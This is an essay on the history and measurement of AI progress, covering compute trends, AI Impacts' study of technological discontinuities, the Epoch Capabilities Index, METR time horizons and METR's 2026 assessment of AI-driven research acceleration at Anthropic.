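AlexNet contained few new ideas. In an email that Grace reprints, Yann LeCun, who had worked on the Bell Labs digit readers, described it as his own old type of network, trained with backpropagation and a few tricks. He attributed its success to a large dataset, eight months of trying things out, and a very fast program for graphics chips that let the team train a model in about a week on one machine.

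From about 2018, developers increasingly trained one large network on general text and then adapted it to many tasks, instead of training a new network for each. The transformer architecture, published in 2017, and large corporate budgets made this possible. The falling loss described by scaling laws encouraged developers to continue. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, adding large-scale reinforcement learning to pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index of capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this training.

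Neither method has yet collapsed as expert systems did. Reasoning models still depend on pretraining, so the last two phases are less separate than they look in the table.

### How long neural networks waited

Neural networks took more than fifty years, from Rosenblatt's machine to AlexNet, to become the dominant approach in AI. For roughly the first half of that time, researchers had no widely known way to train networks with several layers. After that, the main obstacle was a lack of data and compute.

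*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train more than 100 milestone systems since 1952.

| Era | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Deep learning, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

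On these trends, the compute used for a typical milestone system grew about 12,000-fold between 1986 and 2010, then nearly 20-fold more by 2012, for a total of around 200,000-fold. At the earlier rate, the last increase would have taken more than seven years instead of two. The total is rough, because the trend for the first 58 years is based on only 19 systems, but it suggests why a method from 1986 could work so much better in 2012.

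The deep learning era began when the compute used to train models started growing faster. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump in compute around 2010, and couldn't say exactly when the era started. They did find a jump in late 2015, when companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as models on the existing trend, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. But they used their judgement to decide which models belonged to this group, and they acknowledge that the data allow other interpretations.

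They also suspected that the slower growth of the large-scale models was noise, because their sample had only 16 such models. Later data support that suspicion. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a growth rate of 4–5 times a year for both notable and frontier models, and the current estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is 5 times a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, compared with about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> for a typical milestone system in 2010.

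### Were the winters plateaus in ability?

Chess gives the longest record of what programs could do, and neither AI winter is visible in the programs' Elo ratings. These ratings are calculated from the results of games, and a player rated 50 points higher can expect to score about 57%. Grace found that the best programs gained around 50 points a year for four decades, with fairly smooth progress from the 1960s until about 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers 1984 to 2018, which includes the whole second winter, and finds very regular improvement, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

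Go programs improved too, by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, but less steadily. In one series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't improve over another three years. Speech recognition also advanced during the second winter, including at DARPA, whose other AI projects were disappointing at the time.

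However, people measured chess partly because it was easy to measure, and Grace warns that easily measured abilities may improve faster than vaguer ones. The early record for language is mostly missing, since nobody tested parsers on real text before 1989. Researchers mainly had demonstrations. In 1971, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered complicated questions about a table of toy blocks, and many hoped it would lead to programs that understood language in general. It didn't, and Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the dialogue.

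Funding and attention are therefore a poor guide to AI's abilities. Game and speech systems kept improving through the winters. Hand-designed language understanding probably did plateau, but we can't tell whether the funding cuts contributed much, because the difficulties began while money was still plentiful. The clearest slowdown in measured accuracy came in the 2000s, when attendance at AI conferences was already recovering.

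### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known reading of this history comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, the available compute is more or less fixed, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, someone with a more general method and much more compute builds a better one.

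Sutton's lesson fits IBM's speech recognition and AlexNet well. It also fits chess. Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when IBM's Deep Blue used massive search to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Deep Blue was largely hand-designed. The lesson is about using computation, and learning is only one way to do that.

Falling prices also explain less than he suggests. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of that growth to higher spending. If compute had instead kept doubling from its 2010 level every 21.3 months, roughly the rate of Moore's law, a typical milestone system would have reached GPT-3's training compute in about 2064. Because companies decided to pay for more compute, OpenAI reached that level in 2020.

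In the six areas that Grace studied, including chess, Go and factoring, better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. Sutton could reply that he recommends improving general algorithms and objects to hand-coded knowledge. That's reasonable, but it means that waiting for cheaper chips was never enough.

My main doubt is about how much any reading of this history can tell us about the future.

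Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook listed the claim that intelligence requires knowledge as one of the field's few firm results. It dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences because every attempt had failed. Someone judging from the record at that time would have concluded nearly the opposite of what Sutton did. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson keeps proving right but asks what range of problems it applies to, which past successes can't settle.

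### Did learned systems stall more?

Translation programs, expert systems and Cyc stalled because knowledge was hard to write down and keep up to date. Neural networks also stalled, first for lack of a training method and then for lack of data and compute. Cheaper computing eventually helped neural networks directly, but it did little to reduce the number of rules Lenat's team had to write for Cyc. This record therefore doesn't support the idea that search is to blame for slow progress.

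Progress was partly predictable. The best chess programs were rated about 2,000 in 1980, and Kasparov's rating in 1997 was roughly 2,800. Long-run estimates put the programs' improvement at 40 to 50 points a year, a rate at which they would have caught up with him between 1996 and 2000. For neural networks, compute grew steadily for decades, but nobody knew how much the networks needed before they would start winning. Davis's pessimism in 2012 fairly reflected the results he had.

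That comparison is somewhat unfair to learned systems, because it measures steady improvement at one task against the arrival of a new method. Once learned systems worked, they could also improve steadily. In two studies of broadcast news transcription that Grace cites, errors fell by a roughly constant amount each time the training data grew by the same multiple.

Seven phases is also a very small sample, and only six can be compared because the current one hasn't ended. Hand-designed methods led in the first three, and the first and third were the only phases that ended in major cuts. If the two cuts had fallen at random among the six phases, both would have ended hand-designed phases one time in five. The phases also aren't independent, since the same people and ideas carried over from one to the next, and historians could divide the period differently. Most importantly, every phase led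 by learned methods came after every phase led by hand-designed methods, so a difference between the two kinds of system could just as well be due to the falling cost of computing.

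## How often technologies jump ahead of trend

Other technologies offer a larger sample than the seven phases of AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends, including the height of the tallest building, the speed of Atlantic crossings and US deaths from syphilis. Its aim was to find out how often progress jumps ahead of trend, as a baseline for judging whether AI will.

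### From a leap to a number of years

Researchers at AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, and offering bounties of $50 to $500, according to Discover. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they then looked for historical data on a measure related to each suggestion. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and left about fifty unfinished or untouched.

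For each new record in a trend, they calculated how many years early it came:

1. They chose a shape for the earlier progress, nearly always a straight line or an exponential curve, and a starting date.
2. They worked out the average yearly progress between that date and the previous record.
3. They divided the new gain by that rate, which gives the years of progress it represents.
4. They subtracted the years that had actually passed.

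In an example from AI Impacts, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

Because of the last step, catching up after a standstill doesn't count as a jump. If the record had stayed at 600 for 40 years and then reached 680, the jump would be zero, although people at the time would have seen a plateau and then a sudden leap.

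A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judged, without a statistical test, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside it. This judgement matters most when data are sparse. For example, counts of books produced in Western Europe come only every fifty or hundred years, so a reading a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising.

### What the investigation found

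| | Over ten years | Over a century | Over a century and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Events behind the jumps | 63 | 29 | 10 |

One event can produce jumps in several trends, which is why there are fewer events than jumps. These ten events produced the large robust ones:

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at the old rate |
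| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
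| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology jumping ahead of trend. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as effective as TNT by weight to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. But they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so there may have been no jump when measured by cost.

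The first telegraph cable also jumped ahead of trend on only some measures. It took 16 hours to carry 98 words, while a ship took a week or more, but the ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found smooth progress from 1840 to 2015 on a measure that combined how much information a technology could carry and how far.

Some famous inventions produced no jump in the trends AI Impacts checked. US deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely, and an effective drug already existed. The energy of particle accelerators also rose without jumping ten years ahead of trend.

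Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. Six other trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and they had only two jumps, neither large. This makes sense, because builders can push one feature a long way if they neglect the rest. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, compared with about one mile for the previous record, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The steamship *Great Eastern* was unusually large for its time, but it never filled its holds.

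Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first one that could, in 1919, was already about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted a similar jump for missiles, since a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean.

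### How the old trend changes the answer

How far the *Great Eastern* jumped ahead of trend depends heavily on which curve is used for the trend. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. Against a linear or exponential trend, the warships show 11 jumps in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876. Against a hyperbolic trend they show none, and the *Great Eastern* goes from about 400 years ahead of trend to 11 or 13.

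A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which for these ships was in the late 1860s. Suppose that size is proportional to 1 divided by the number of years left before that date. With 15 years left, a ship five times the trend size is as large as the trend would reach with three years left, so it is 12 years early. No ship built then, however large, could be more than 15 years early. This curve removes the jumps, but it also predicted infinitely large ships within about a decade, which is a good reason to distrust it. In fact, it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

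World output raises the same difficulty. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve, so one could call the whole record continuous, but one could also say that the Industrial Revolution came without warning.

The choice of time window matters too, and can make a real jump disappear. Suppose the record in the earlier example began at 500, took 50 years to reach 600, leapt to 800 five years later, and reached 1,000 five years after that. The size of the second leap depends on which years set the old rate:

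| Years used for the old rate | Units a year | Size of the second leap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first 50 | 2 | 95 years |
| All 55 | 5.5 | 32 years |
| The last five | 40 | None |

AI Impacts usually kept the old trend until there had been two fast steps in a row. Land speed records show how much the choice of trend can matter. They rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled car, then by 164 a year. No car was as much as ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records, but AI Impacts found four jumps of 12 to 25 years when it split the history into several lines.

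### AlexNet and chess

AI Impacts tested only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years. The first was the error rate in the ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses an error rate of 16.4% for AlexNet, which put it three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal (1 divided by the error rate).

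The contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the trend is the difference between two winners' error rates. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and fell by about 2.4 points in 2011. If it had fallen by only 0.9 points, the same method would put AlexNet 11 years ahead on the raw error rate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions an earlier image contest, Pascal VOC, which began in 2005 and may offer a longer baseline, although the two contests used different images.

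The chess result is much firmer because it rests on ratings from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. Some of it came from faster computers, which the Swedish association that compiled the ratings adopted that year, as Grace had found in 2013. The average program gained 120 points, or 2.4 years of progress at the usual 50 points a year. But a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and ratings also jumped on two other lists, at least one of which had not changed its hardware.

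Steady growth in computing power probably helped keep progress in chess smooth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) used records going back to 1957 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The 88% figure probably exaggerates the role of hardware, because software improved over the same years and a regression can't easily separate the two effects. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, would still rate about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, the year when IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. Ratings could therefore have jumped well ahead of trend if someone had found all of the later software ideas at once, but programmers found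 them gradually.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

AI Impacts' list doesn't include Go, where Yudkowsky thinks progress broke from the trend. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him arguing that DeepMind's AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology but played far better than its predecessors.

AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, was less surprising given the long-run trend than it was to most commentators. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, recalls that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from past improvement and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was a year too early. But progress slowed after 2011, and anyone who extrapolated from a later year, such as 2014, would have expected a longer wait. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone,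 thought it would take about another decade.

Brundage argues that AlphaGo looks less sudden after adjusting for the hardware and staff DeepMind put into it. The largest version DeepMind tested ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, much more hardware than any earlier Go program had used. A smaller version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the Go program Crazy Stone. Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between a good amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most rival programs were built by one or two people or a small university group.

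This adjustment shows where the jump came from but doesn't remove it. Predicting when a program would beat a Go champion required predicting that a rich company would take an interest in the game. Even if skill rises smoothly with computing power, a company can produce a leap in skill by suddenly spending a hundred times more on computing power.

Hardware is also a weaker explanation for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games. Thompson and colleagues put it at 5,135 points, compared with 3,800 for the human champion. They found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, so the 1,335-point difference equals about 16 years of average progress. If AlphaGo was roughly level with the best humans in 2016, its successor was about 14 years ahead of trend. The estimate is crude, partly because ratings so far above any human's depend on games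 between programs. But at their rate of 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, computing power would have had to grow about 270,000-fold to account for the gain. AlphaGo Zero was probably a jump of more than ten years, and better methods probably caused much of it.

### From ships and bridges to AI

AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, but warns against using this figure as the chance that an AI trend contains one. It picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods. They also counted a jump only if there were at least two earlier records, which excluded any ability that nobody had measured before, however surprising it was.

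A reader commenting on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects more broadly that nobody would have thought to plot explosive power before nuclear weapons made it interesting. This is a fair point about explosives, but it applies less well to Go, where Yamashita plotted the trend five years before the event.

The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year, or about 2% over twenty years, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend. If jumps depend on how much progress a field makes rather than on how many years pass, the 14% figure is the better guide for a field that moves as fast as AI.

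Measuring a jump by the years of past progress it equals also makes fast trends look smoother than slow ones. A quantity that grows by 1% a year makes a ten-year jump if it rises by about 10% at once, while one that doubles every year has to rise about a thousandfold. AlexNet cut the best error rate by more than a third in a single year, which was still well short of a ten-year jump. A fast-moving field could therefore surprise people repeatedly without a discontinuity as AI Impacts defines it.

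How far a program jumps ahead of trend can depend on how its score is expressed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy has a ceiling, while the number of nines in a reliability figure (90%, 99%, 99.9%) does not. Suppose programs took ten years to cut their error rate on a task from 100% to 10%, and a year later a new program cut it to 0.1%. Accuracy had been rising by 9 percentage points a year and rose by 9.9 in the last year, so the new program arrived about a month ahead of trend. Measured in nines, the earlier programs took ten years to gain one and the new program added two in a year, so it arrived 19 years ahead of trend.

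Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because the first records on a steeper trend will often look like jumps from the old one. The finding may still be the most useful one for AI, because it makes a sudden gain a reason to check whether the whole trend has become steeper.

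## Capability trends since 2022

People usually track progress in language models with two measures. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Both use a logistic model to put AI models and tasks on one scale.

### How the ECI works

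Epoch AI gets around the floor and ceiling of any single benchmark by linking many of them through the models that have taken more than one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the equation behind it:

score = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub> · (*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

Here *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>*b*</sub> sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. The function σ is a logistic curve running from 0 to 1. With α<sub>*b*</sub> = 1, it gives these scores:

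| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
| --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

If one model scores 88% on this benchmark and another scores 27%, the first is three units more capable. Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a program fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the scores at once. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

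The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Lewis notes that Epoch AI originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150.

### How METR measures time horizons

The ECI estimates a task's difficulty from how well models do on it. METR instead uses the time people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe the original method:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a program could score. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The longest took about 30 hours.
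2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded.
3. They had 13 models attempt the tasks.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the human time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log<sub>2</sub> *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, which is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. For a model with a one-hour horizon and β = 0.6, the curve gives:

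| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

I chose 0.6 because it makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

METR ignores how long the model takes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task and found that all the attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If attempts were independent, the fitted curves would imply about 60%. So a model with a one-hour horizon can do some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance at each.

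### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They thought the trend might have sped up in 2024, but had few models to judge by. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

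| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The 2019 figure for the new tasks reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models.)

METR updated the trend again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so most of the change from seven months was already visible by January.

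The difference between the two rates compounds quickly. Five hours is about where Claude Opus 4.5 stood in late 2025, and from there the two rates give:

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 9 hours | 16 hours |
| One year | 16 hours | 50 hours |
| Two years | 54 hours | 508 hours |

Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. A model that can complete five-hour tasks would progress to month-long tasks in about three years at the first rate and in a year and a half at the second.

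The faster rate may not last. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. METR's November rate is also about tenfold a year, but a trend fitted over several years would take time to reflect a recent slowdown.

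### The slope is sturdier than the hours

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain, especially for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly every task in METR's suite, so few were left to show its limit. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take them eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

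In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

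An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow. If the true horizons are half the published ones, a published rise from 5 hours to 10 is really a rise from 2.5 to 5, which is still one doubling. The factor can be large, since Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems.

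If the error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people grows with task length, it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, those tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR estimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than published. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR revised its tasks, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

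Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve, and fitted it to 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

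They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it nearly matched METR's published trend. The flat stretch affects what a given number of minutes means more than it affects the shape of the trend. But they warn that the relation could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those they studied, and METR has since added such tasks.

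### The plateau debate after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people took it as a sign that progress was levelling off. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by about then. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress that year was probably somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. He put the horizon's doubling time at 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. He thought a one-time bump from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could explain the faster rate, with progress since then closer to the old pace.

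Results on METR's new tasks weaken the suggestion that progress had returned to its historical pace. The new tasks raised the time-horizon estimate for o3 from 94 to 121 minutes and for GPT-5 from 138 to 214. OpenAI released the two models about 16 weeks apart, so the gain between them implies a doubling time of roughly 204 days on the old tasks and 137 on the new ones. The error ranges are too wide to trust either number, but the choice of tasks may partly explain why progress seemed to have returned to its historical pace in August.

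Time horizons kept rising. Three months after GPT-5, Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. In early 2026, the estimate for Opus 4.6 passed the eight hours that Greenblatt had considered possible half a year earlier. He was right that there had been no very large jump, but the trend was already steeper than the one Kwa and colleagues had published.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight curves on each:

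- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that steepen over time, from one that steepens only slowly to a hyperbola

Epoch AI used cross-validation to avoid favouring the most flexible curve. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its prediction error over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated this. It also checked whether dropping a single model or a short stretch of data would change which curve did best.

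A single straight line best described the trend on WeirdML V2. On the other three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the trend best overall. On those measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The acceleration is more certain than its size, because several of the steepening curves fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Epoch AI also can't say which change caused it. Around the same time, developers started using more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and used more compute to run them. The test describes the acceleration well but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it, because in mid-2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a trend to.

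WeirdML V2 may differ because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

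Since reasoning models arrived, success rates have also been rising fastest on harder tasks than they did before. *CurveShift* (2026) shows that a single ability, rising at the same pace for every task, predicts most of this shift, so most of it need not reflect a new kind of ability. In the earlier example with β = 0.6, lengthening a model's horizon from one hour to two raises its success on one-hour tasks by 15 percentage points, but on one-minute tasks by only one point, because the model already completed nearly all of those. The fastest gains therefore move towards longer tasks as the horizon grows.

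### Twice as fast in what units?

Epoch AI's comparison assumes that a point on the ECI, or a doubling of the time horizon, is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has a constant unit. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is as large as one from 30°C to 40°C, but nobody can show that a rise in ECI from 130 to 140 is as large as one from 140 to 150. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from a time horizon of about five hours to one of 12, is larger than all the progress before it when measured in hours, but is a little over one doubling.

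The logistic function determines the size of the ECI's intervals. In the table above, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as going from 88% to 95% on every benchmark with the same slope, but other functions fit the data about as well. Lewis thinks this choice has only a minor effect on the overall trend. He is more worried that people design benchmarks around current models. The formula uses the same curve for all benchmarks, so if newer ones respond differently to a given gain in ability, a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models. The speed-up from 2024 in both the ECI and time horizons could then come from a shared flaw, in which case the two measures would not independently confirm it.

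METR's use of human completion times helps somewhat, because those times don't depend on how models score, but METR still chooses the tasks. Lewis also points out that a model's time horizon is close to an exponential function of its total score on METR's suite, so the two famous charts show much the same thing on different vertical scales.

I think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say how much more capable AI has become or that it is improving "twice as fast" in an absolute sense.

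Whether a doubling of the time horizon is a true unit of capability matters less for forecasting. If the logarithm of the time horizon keeps rising linearly, people can extend the trend to predict which tasks models will be able to do next year. Someone deciding whether to give a model a week-long programming job cares about the length of the job anyway.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The next claim of acceleration came from inside an AI developer. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on unreleased models. METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact confidential information.

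Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the baseline period came after the first reasoning models, so this would be a further speed-up beyond the one Epoch AI found.

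The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which METR calls AECI:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, which put it 0.9 years ahead of trend after one year. That lead is far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted, but the faster rate would matter a great deal if it continued. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

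METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

Doubling the pace this way would take a very large gain in research productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates the gain needed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each had contributed half, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, improving methods three times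 as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for a range of assumptions, and for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. This gives METR's view some support, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence, and the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration.

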